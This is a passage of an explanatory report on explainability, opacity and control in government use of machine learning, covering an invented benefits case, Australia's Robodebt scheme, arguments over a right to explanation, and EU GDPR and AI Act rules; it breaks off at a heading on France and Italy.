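# Explainability and control in government use of machine learning

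## How governments use machine learning, and who wants it explained

Public bodies use machine learning to decide which benefit claims to check, how much care an applicant needs, which families to visit first and what a letter should say. A machine learning model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a rule that developers fit to data from past cases instead of writing by hand. Explainability is the extent to which somebody can say why a model produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. Control is the power that the public body, its overseers and the courts have over the system, including the power to test it, limit it, correct its results and switch it off. Much of the demand for explainability comes from the hope that it will bring control.

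Four uses recur, and one is selecting cases. When an agency has more cases than its inspectors can handle, a model ranks them and staff work down the list until they run out of hours. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023), which draws on more than a hundred projects with governments and nonprofits, mentions a rental inspections team that could visit only about 300 buildings a month. For such a team, the useful measure of a model is how many of those 300 buildings turn out to have problems. Australia's federal benefits agency has described machine learning uses for fraud and debt, but iTnews reported at the time that they were a "long, long way" from production (*Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*).

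Other systems assess eligibility or need. In Australian aged care, a human assessor enters information about an older person into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm then assigns a funding level. In *Aged care single assessment system*, the Australian National Audit Office calls this algorithm rules-based. It is therefore not machine learning, but a learned model could do the same job.

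The third use is forecasting risk, which overlaps with the selection of cases. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that was fitted to historical child welfare records and scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect.

Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it, are the newest kind of machine learning in government. Officials can use them to summarise case files or draft letters, and some governments let the public question one directly. New York City did this with MyCity, a chatbot for business owners. Rystrøm and colleagues treat MyCity as a warning because the city had not tested it enough on local law, and its answers wrongly stated that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

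### One claim, from data to letter

Irene Walsh, an invented claimant, cooks in a hotel during the tourist season and claims a fortnightly income-support payment in the months when the hotel has no work for her. The agency holds her claim form, the income she has reported each fortnight, her address history and a feed of wage data from the tax office. Every month a model processes these records for all current claimants and gives each claim a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely an investigator is to find an overpayment. Its developers trained it on several years of claims that investigators had already checked. Walsh scores 83. The agency has enough staff to investigate the 400 highest-scoring claims, and hers is among them.

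A caseworker opens the file and sees the score beside a short list of factors. The top factor is that the tax data show two employers and Walsh has declared only one. The hotel changed its registered company name mid-season, and the tax office recorded the same job twice. The caseworker, who has thirty other files to close that week, concludes that Walsh hid a second job and decides that she must repay $1,900. A language model drafts the letter and the caseworker signs it. Walsh reads that a review of her circumstances found undeclared income and that she has 28 days to pay. The letter contains nothing about a model, a score or a second employer.

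### Kinds of system and kinds of opacity

The agency could have used simpler software. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote, such as one that flags every claim where the tax data list more employers than the claimant declared. Anyone who read that rule would know why it flagged Walsh's claim. Developers derive an interpretable model from past cases, but a trained person can still read how each input changes the output. Its short list of weights might give every claim 20 points, add 45 for an undeclared employer and add 9 for each change of address in two years. Walsh, who moved twice, would score 83.

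People cannot see how a black-box model reaches its results, either because it is too complex to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Walsh's actual score came from a complex model, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees using about two hundred inputs. The factors on the caseworker's screen are therefore also an estimate, computed afterward by separate software. This is usually called a post-hoc explanation.

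Rystrøm and colleagues use a finer classification, with five classes. They separate systems when the difference matters to a public value, for instance because it changes whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic. Hand-coded systems are rule-based, while glass-box systems are learned models whose logic experts can inspect. The Allegheny tool is a glass box, since auditors can read the weight on each variable. Even experts cannot inspect the logic of black-box systems. General-purpose systems, such as language models, are black boxes that an outside company has usually trained for no particular task, so the agency cannot inspect the training or the logic. Agentic systems are general-purpose systems that also take a series of actions in other software, and an agency has to supervise them while they run.

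The typology includes the caveat that its categories blur. A regression with thousands of variables is a glass box, but nobody can take in all of it. A short written rule can discriminate in practice. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment may disadvantage women on maternity leave. The typology is still useful because the research literature is imprecise about which kind of system it covers. Among 91 influential papers that Rystrøm and colleagues coded, 31% motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the studied system could support.

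Complexity is only one of the things that could keep Walsh from learning how she got an 83. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes. The first is secrecy, where the developer keeps the training data or the model inside the organisation. The second is lack of expertise, where the material is open but the person looking at it cannot understand it. The third is complexity, where the model optimises over so many dimensions at once that its workings do not match the way people reason. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated the three because each calls for different interventions.

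*The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) matches remedies to forms of opacity. Independent experts could advise affected people who lack the skills, and agencies could avoid complexity by choosing models that people can interpret, though these would perhaps be less accurate. Secrecy is harder to remove because companies and governments both have an interest in it. A remedy for the wrong form of opacity achieves little. If the agency published its code, the secrecy would end, but Walsh still wouldn't understand the code. An expert could read it for her, but might also be unable to follow a model with several hundred decision trees.

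*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives another reason not to take an agency's claim of technical opacity at face value. The agency that makes the decisions also chooses the algorithm, and therefore how opaque it is. It may benefit from some opacity, which can shield it from accountability. Even when a model really can't be explained, the agency can often disclose other information that helps people hold it to account.

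The aged-care tool's algorithm runs on rules, yet Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, called it a "technological black box" in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how the inputs produced the results. The department had released material on the classification algorithm earlier that month, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use that material to reproduce an assessment.

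### What the claimant could ask for

People who want Walsh's agency to be more open may want quite different things. One is transparency, which means giving the public or overseers information about the system, starting with the fact that it exists. Transparency would have let Walsh know, before any letter came, that a model ranks claims using tax data. Agencies often fail to provide even this much. In January 2026, Australia's information commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 federal agencies authorized to automate decisions. *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (iTnews) reports that only four disclosed that they did so.

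A general (or global) explanation of the model would tell Walsh what tends to push scores up across all claims, and a local one would tell her what pushed hers up. The local one would be very useful to her, because it would mention two employers and she would spot the mistake. But it would not justify the debt, because a high score is grounds for opening a file, and the law does not make anyone repay money for having one.

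Reasons are the facts and legal grounds on which the agency justifies its decision. In Walsh's case, they would be that she earned a certain sum in certain fortnights and that a named provision reduced her entitlement by a certain amount. An agency could give full reasons like these without mentioning the model, and even a perfect explanation of the model does not guarantee that the agency has adequate reasons.

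Contestability is the practical ability to get the decision changed. Walsh would need a reviewer with power to cancel the debt, time to get a letter from the hotel, and preferably a halt to collection in the meantime. In the aged care cases that Aged Care Guide counts, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while another 215 applicants withdrew. People who appeal probably have better grounds than those who don't, so these figures are a poor guide to the tool's overall error rate. But they show that many people had a good case that front-line assessors had no power to act on, because assessors cannot replace the tool's result.

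Walsh is one of four audiences for an explanation, along with the caseworker, the auditor or court, and the public. Amarasinghe and colleagues identify five purposes that explanations serve in public policy work. They apply to Walsh's agency as follows.

| Purpose | Who uses the explanation | In Walsh's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging the model | Developers | Notice that the model leans on a data field nobody should trust |
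| Deciding whether to adopt it | Senior officials, regulators | Judge whether the factors behind high scores make sense |
| Deciding whether to act on a score | Caseworker | See that the 83 hangs on a doubtful employer record |
| Deciding how to act | Caseworker | Choose between a phone call, a request for payslips and a full investigation |
| Recourse | Claimant | Dispute the wrong record, or learn what to change next time |

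Caseworkers need explanations that help them tell a model's correct flags from its wrong ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that picks homes for lead inspection in a city where 5% of homes have a hazard. If 30% of its picks are right, it finds hazards at six times the rate of random inspection, but it is still wrong about seven homes in ten. An official who follows such a model without question will therefore be acting on wrong predictions most of the time.

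The factors behind one score are less useful to an auditor or a court. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves across thousands of claims and whether it treats some groups worse, while a court reviewing Walsh's debt wants the facts and the legal power behind it. The public, which the five purposes hardly cover, needs a general account that is detailed enough to debate whether the agency should be scoring claimants at all.

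### Pressure from both sides

In Australia, the demand for openness comes from several public institutions. The Ombudsman opened the aged-care investigation in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission, in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), asked for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. The Senate passed a bill that would let professionals override the tool, but the lower house had not yet passed it when iTnews reported on it. The government has also assigned the Attorney-General to draft a framework for automated decisions. Elsewhere, the demand comes from legislation, such as the European Union's rules on a right to explanation.

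Governments also face an opposing pressure to save money and move quickly, and there are legitimate complaints behind it. According to the audit office, about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged-care assessment as of October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days. The health department also defends standard scoring as a way to share limited funds consistently. In June 2026 Parliament was debating a bill to rein in the cost of the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disability. Writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher accept that machines can take over simple decisions with clear criteria, as calculators do with long division. They object that the bill would also automate decisions that require discretion, where officials must weigh factors and no single answer is right. The bill would also remove the regular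 internal review of those decisions, leaving it to the agency's chief executive to intervene.

### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt also began as a savings measure. A cabinet committee approved it in March 2015 for that year's budget, and its purpose was to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method step by step. The system took a person's income for the whole year from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. In symbols, with $Y$ for the year's income and $r_t$ for the income reported in fortnight $t$, it computed

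$$d_t = \frac{Y}{26} - r_t$$

and treated any positive $d_t$ as a sign of hidden earnings. The agency then invited the person to prove otherwise, and demanded repayment from those who could not.

Suppose Walsh's agency had done this. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights at the hotel, $26,000 in all, and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her income is $1,000 a fortnight. The system would wrongly count $1,000 of unreported income in each fortnight on benefits, or $13,000 in total, though she earned all of that money in fortnights when she claimed no benefits.

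Robodebt was unlawful, even though its method of averaging income over the financial year involved no machine learning and was simple enough to check by hand. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and Victoria Legal Aid argued in its court submissions that social security law did not make the financial year a relevant period. The legal magazine LSJ points out that the method also reversed the burden of proof, since recipients had to disprove debts that the agency had never established. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia recorded the government's admission that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. The government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

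The algorithm's simplicity helped its critics. By the end of 2016 they were publicly attacking the averaging as inaccurate and possibly unlawful, and the same fault in a black-box model might have taken longer to find. But the scheme ran until late 2019, because overseers lacked information that no explanation of the algorithm could have given them. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law.

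The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that wherever government automates decisions, there should be a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of the process, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the health department had met neither recommendation in its use of the aged-care tool. Four months earlier, a judge had approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 Robodebt claimants. That settlement brought the scheme's cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

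## Why the state might owe people an explanation, and what could replace it

People who think the state must explain its models usually rely on some version of the following argument.

1. Public power must be justified to the people subject to it.
2. A justification has to consist of reasons that those people can assess.
3. An opaque model cannot supply such reasons.
4. Therefore the state may not rest decisions on an opaque model.

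"Opaque" here means too complex to follow, since the owner of a merely secret model could disclose it. Much also depends on what "rest on" means. Walsh's agency used her score to decide whether to open her file, but the debt was supposed to rest on facts that a caseworker had established.

### Power that people cannot avoid

Walsh cannot take her claim to a rival benefits agency the way a dissatisfied shopper can try another shop. *The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, bases a moral right to explanation on this difference. Some institutions hold authority over people who have no real way to leave, and their officials can act on bad reasons. People in that position have a strong interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which means having a say in the rules, planning their lives around them and getting mistakes corrected. The argument applies to any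 opaque bureaucracy, and Vredenburgh opens with the example of Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man never learns what he is charged with.

The first premise also has a constitutional defence. Yeung and Weller note that government decision-makers in a constitutional democracy must exercise their authority lawfully. An official who cannot say which facts and legal power support a decision cannot show that it was lawful. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. On this view, the state owes an account to everyone, including people who never receive a letter.

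A critic can agree that power needs a justification but deny that the state must offer one to each person. A benefits system, for example, might be justified if it pays the right people the right amounts. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are hard or even impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes matter but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

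Outcomes matter, but they are not a sufficient justification. If a system gets 99 cases in 100 right, the person whose case it got wrong still has a complaint, which the 99 correct decisions don't resolve. The agency also usually chooses which outcomes to measure. So the first premise still holds, though it doesn't settle what form the justification should take.

### Reasons or proof that the system works

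The simplest defence of the second premise is that reasons let people correct errors, as Walsh could have done if her letter had mentioned the two employers. Vredenburgh argues that evidence without reasons is often not enough, citing Kyle Behm, who was turned down for every one of a series of low-skilled jobs. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known that they could challenge the test. They would have needed to hear what rule the employers were applying and why the employers thought it was a good one.

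By giving reasons, the state also shows respect for a person's agency. It treats Walsh as someone who can argue back or do things differently next season, rather than only telling her what will happen to her.

Medicine gives reasons to doubt that the state owes people an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a plausible theory held that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, and many women had the operation before clinical trials disproved the theory. If proven reliability matters more than explanation in government decisions too, a public body that picks a less accurate model because people can understand it may harm the people it means to respect.

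The medical analogy is weaker for government. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle points out that doctor and patient both want an accurate diagnosis, while most public policy has to balance competing interests. A patient can also usually refuse a drug. Even within medicine, the argument has limits. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

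A related proposal is to justify the system as a whole instead of each result. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, distinguish two things that American law asks of government. Fishbowl transparency lets the public see what officials are doing, through open meetings and released documents. Reasoned transparency requires officials to say why they did it. Black-box models chiefly threaten the second, but Coglianese and Lehr think that an agency can still meet the legal standard. It would disclose

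- what the model predicts and what it is set to optimise
- the data it used about the person
- how often it errs on test cases
- proof that the software ran correctly in that person's case.

They compare the model to a thermometer. To penalise a business for storing food too warm, the government has to show that the thermometer is accurate and that the inspector used it properly, but it isn't expected to explain how thermometers work.

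The comparison holds when the model measures something that others can check. The business can bring a second thermometer, and Walsh can prove how many employers she had. But no fact available today can settle whether a forecast that a family will neglect a child is right. Coglianese and Lehr also expect agencies to meet the accuracy test easily. They reason that agencies adopt machine learning because it beats the alternatives, but an agency would have to show that for its own model.

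Houston's school district rated teachers with a contractor's secret algorithm and could dismiss those who scored badly. The teachers sued, and a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to a jury because they could not verify their own scores. General assurances about the system gave teachers no way to find an error in an individual score.

### The double standard

In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) defend the third premise against the objection that software can now explain black-box models. They call such post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" and would rather have policymakers face the choice between an interpretable model and one that may be more accurate.

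An interpretable model may not supply good reasons either. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems that critics often conflate. An inscrutable model is opaque in the sense used here. A nonintuitive model may have rules that anyone can read, but people cannot see why those rules should predict anything. People who judge a list of factors to be fair are mostly relying on intuition, and machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that defy intuition. Selbst and Barocas therefore want explanations of both the model and how developers built it.

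Coglianese and Lehr answer that an agency doesn't have to show an intuitive link between a factor and an outcome. That seems right for deciding which restaurants to inspect, but it is much less convincing when a factor reduces what somebody is entitled to. The factor then works as a legal condition, and only lawmakers or an agency they have authorised should add legal conditions.

The best-known objection to the third premise is that human officials are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that people often don't know why they made a decision and invent respectable reasons afterward. Judges give reasons, but research on prejudicial publicity suggests that it affects them much as it affects jurors. Appeal courts are also reluctant to disturb a trial judge's view of which witness to believe. Nobody expects judges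 to explain their decisions in terms of neurons, and Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of models should be pitched at the same level as human reasons, for example by stating which factors weighed most or what change would have produced a different result. They favour a right to explanation but object to versions that demand access to the model's internal workings. They think the standard should normally depend on the stakes, not on who or what is deciding.

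Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. There are several reasons to think this double standard is partly justified.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill grants that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is safer than that of models. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so their hidden workings are fairly uniform and their failings are familiar. Models are trained on very different data and change fast, and they may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. A manager knows to watch for a caseworker who dislikes single mothers, but might never think to watch for a model that reacts to hotels changing their names.

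Developers are also more responsible for how a model behaves because they can redesign it, which nobody can do to a caseworker's brain. When a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max crashed and killed 189 people, the useful explanation was that the designers had let the control software rely heavily on one sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would have explained little.

I find a third difference in what reasons do once an official has given them.

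A caseworker who gives "undeclared income from a second employer" as the reason for a debt may be rationalising a hunch, but Walsh can disprove that reason, which would leave the debt with no basis. Giving the reason also commits the agency to treating the next claimant the same way. A list of influential factors does not commit the agency in this way, because it can concede that one factor was wrong and still keep the result.

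That difference also shows that the third premise is too broad. An agency can use an unreadable model to find cases and still give full reasons, provided its officials establish the facts themselves. The premise holds when the model's output is the ground for the decision.

### What could stand in for an explanation

Simple explanations of individual results may be too crude to help anyone, and detailed personal ones would cost too much. Vredenburgh therefore argues for a more limited right, under which decision-makers owe people a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, together with free experts who can help apply it. A general description can be very useful. Once Robodebt's averaging method was public, people could spot the error in their own debts. The experts could be much like old-fashioned caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received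 notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing.

Vredenburgh would still rule out opaque models for high-stakes decisions that impose a harm or withhold an entitlement, because people must have the chance to learn how to comply with the rules. Vredenburgh allows more abstract explanations for benefits that people compete for, such as jobs, where it matters more that everyone is equally well informed.

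In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes three substitutes for explanation when nobody can explain the individual decision. The public body would publish stable principles stating what the model is for and what it will not do. It would send people short, plain letters giving reasons when the consequences are significant. It would also guarantee a review in which people can contest the outcome and get a reply that addresses what they said.

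Published principles could have helped in Britain in 2020, when the government cancelled school exams and used an algorithm to assign grades. According to Coyle, the algorithm gave most weight to matching each school's past results, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that had usually done badly. It left out small classes, which spared many private schools. The unstated aim was to prevent grade inflation, and Coyle suggests that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if the government had announced that aim beforehand. But no explanation of the model could have made it fair to individual pupils. Coyle also warns that political compromises often survive because nobody spells out the aims, so publishing them can reopen the dispute.

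The letters are harder to get right. Walsh's letter was short and plain, but still useless to her. An agency can state the facts behind a decision only if somebody has established them. If it has only the model's score, its letter will be vague or will present a post-hoc explanation as though it were a reason.

Abiri judges success by legitimacy, meaning a widespread belief among the governed that power is being exercised rightfully. This raises a further problem, because the first premise is about whether the power is actually justified, and people can be wrong about that. Abiri cites a study in China in which the bare forms of legality raised perceived legitimacy even for online censorship. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", where an organisation publishes rules and holds consultations that don't constrain what it does. A public body should therefore judge its substitutes for explanation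 by how many wrong decisions they correct, as well as by whether people feel better treated.

### Two test cases

Suppose an agency uses a model that people can't interpret to decide benefit claims, and it refuses 100 eligible people a month, where officials used to refuse 400. Anyone refused can ask for a review, and within a week an official who has not seen the model's output decides the claim afresh and gives reasons. Payments continue in the meantime.

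The argument seems too strict in forbidding this arrangement. Still, the appeal only helps people who use it, and as Vredenburgh points out, people without an explanation may not know whether to appeal. If 40 of the 100 appeal and win, 60 wrong refusals stand. For the officials to do as well, their reasoned letters would have to get 340 of their 400 errors corrected, or 85%. That is possible but difficult, so the model is probably better on errors alone.

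The arrangement is acceptable because the reviewer can apply the legal test without the model. Claimants can also read that test in advance and plan around it. If the law instead made eligibility depend on the model's forecast, the reviewer would have nothing to examine and an appeal would be pointless. The argument's conclusion therefore needs to be narrower. The state may let an opaque model make a first decision if anyone affected can quickly have it replaced by a reasoned one, but it may not make the model's output the final ground for taking away something a person is entitled to.

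Now suppose the agency chooses whom to investigate with a five-line scorecard that anyone can read. One line adds 20 points if the claimant's surname begins with a letter after S. The training data contains more overpayments for these surnames because investigators used to start each month at the end of the alphabet, had more time for those files and so found more overpayments in them. Walsh can check every point of her score, so the third premise does not apply, but a surname is still no reason to investigate anyone.

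The scorecard would not show where the pattern came from. Finding that out would require examining the history of the data, as Selbst and Barocas recommend. Readability still helps, because a claimant or a journalist could spot the odd line in a minute. In a model with two hundred inputs, testers would find the same flaw only if they thought to compare surnames. Appeals would not expose it either, because late-alphabet claimants who really had been overpaid would lose, and nobody would notice that early-alphabet claimants in the same position had escaped a check.

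### Which purposes a substitute can serve

The two cases suggest that substitutes work best for correcting individual decisions and worst for discovering what is wrong with the model.

| Purpose of the explanation | Possible substitute | Can it serve the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a factual error in one case | Access to one's own data and a fresh decision by an independent reviewer | Yes, if people know that there is something to dispute |
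| Show that a decision was lawful | A letter stating the facts and the legal provision | Yes, if officials established the facts without relying on the score |
| Show that the system is reliable | Published test results and outside audits | Yes, for the outcomes and groups that the tests cover |
| Let the public debate the aims | Published principles, adopted before the model goes into use | Yes for the aims, but not for how the model pursues them |
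| Let people plan their conduct | Published eligibility rules and free advisers | Only if those rules, and not the score, decide the outcome |
| Expose an irrelevant or unfair factor | Tests across groups and records of how developers built the model | Partly, because testers may not think to look for it |
| Tell a person why the model singled them out | None | No |

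## What the law requires a public body to explain

In many legal systems, an authority must give reasons when it decides against someone. French and Italian statutes require reasons for most such decisions. English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but particular statutes and the rules of fairness often create one. Walsh's letter probably failed to meet the duty to give reasons because it left out the second employer, but it probably didn't have to mention the model. Rules for automated decisions require more, and most of them depend on how much of the work a person did.

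### The GDPR and what counts as a decision

The most influential of these rules is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if national or EU law authorises it. Public bodies mostly need the legal exception, and the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. For consent and contracts, Article 22 itself requires that the person can at least have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

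Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation that controls data about them (the "controller") for a copy of that data. If the controller makes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to give the information about logic and consequences without being asked.

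Organisations could easily evade these requirements by having one of them compute a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A person whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision, but the lender did not know how the score worked and so could not have explained it either.

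The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

A human decision at the end of the process therefore doesn't always take a case outside Article 22. But how strongly officials draw on a score varies and is hard to prove. If they confirm 98 of every 100 recommendations, a court can't tell from that percentage alone whether the model is very good or nobody is checking. The court would also need to know how long officials spend on a file, what they look at besides the score, and what happens to officials who disagree with it.

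### A refusal over ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what a controller has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the check. The company went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the Austrian court thought this was too little for her to understand her score.

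The company then supplied nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. Yet the score the company had sent CK showed very good credit, so it could hardly have been the reason for refusing her.

CK sued to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company owed her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its explanation was accurate. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

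In some language versions of the GDPR, "meaningful" information mainly means useful or relevant information, while in others it mainly means important information. The CJEU decided that these meanings complement each other. It also reasoned that the information is meant to help people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for them. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Legal scholars had argued for years over whether the GDPR contained this right, because the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble.

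The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not binding, adds that she must understand how the controller used them. Because of the word "actually", if the profile that led to the refusal differed from the one CK received, the company must give her the one it used and explain the difference. The requirement also creates a difficulty for agencies that rely on post-hoc explanations, because these only estimate the procedure applied.

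A controller cannot meet its duty to explain by handing over a formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Court ruled that complexity does not release a controller from that duty. Walsh's agency could not satisfy the GDPR by sending her several hundred decision trees, or refuse to explain because there are so many.

The Court suggested, as one acceptable method, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Under the simple scorecard described earlier, the agency could tell Walsh that she would have scored 38 instead of 83 if her record had listed one employer instead of two. She would see the mistake at once. But the agency could also truthfully tell her that she would have scored 65 if she had not moved house twice, which would not reveal the mistake. The Court did not specify which changes a controller must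 report.

Trade secrets no longer justify a flat refusal to explain. A controller that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which ruled out access, as a general rule, where it would compromise a trade secret. CK may therefore never see the formula, but the authority or court can compare it with what the company told her.

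Enforcing the right to an explanation in court can be slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and it then sent the case back to Vienna. National law can also limit the right for certain public purposes, including social security, if the limit is necessary and proportionate. A benefits agency could ask its legislature for such a limit by arguing that explanations would help people avoid its checks.

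### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people affected by "high-risk" systems a second right to explanation. Annex III lists most of the uses relevant to this report, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model used to detect overpayments probably belongs on that list, although an agency might argue that the model is only used to select which files to examine.

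Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person has this right when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of such a system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the text does not say "solely", the person has a right to an explanation even if an official considers the output before signing the decision.

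The explanation required by Article 86 is less detailed than the one CK won. It must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 does not require an account of the model's logic or give a right to human review. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person with a claim under the GDPR would use that first.

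The GDPR covers automated processing by any technique, including the averaging used in Robodebt, but the AI Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Article 86 of the AI Act would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt or the rules-based algorithm in Australia's aged-care tool.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the EU's AI Act. The delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of organisations that build or use these systems. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

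Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk was postponed. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so the right does not yet apply to any system. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III and that the list already exists. The amending regulation does not settle which reading is correct.

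Even on the claimant's reading, people will have trouble using the right, because the EU has postponed the duty to tell them that a high-risk system played a part in their case. Until that duty applies, Walsh could have a right to an explanation of a model that the Act doesn't require anyone to tell her about.

Systems in use before the new date have longer to comply. The Act applies to them only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that installs a model in 2027 and makes no significant change to its design could have almost three years before the Act's duties apply to it.

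The European Commission has also proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate bill that is not yet law. Its proposal would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. The second change would matter more to lenders than to public bodies, which rely on legislation rather than contracts. By March 2026, the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

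The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. The European Parliament should have its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two sides can then start to negotiate. Article 22 is unchanged for now.

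### France and Italy

National courts have gone further than EU law in one respect, by asking whether an authority understands its own algorithm.

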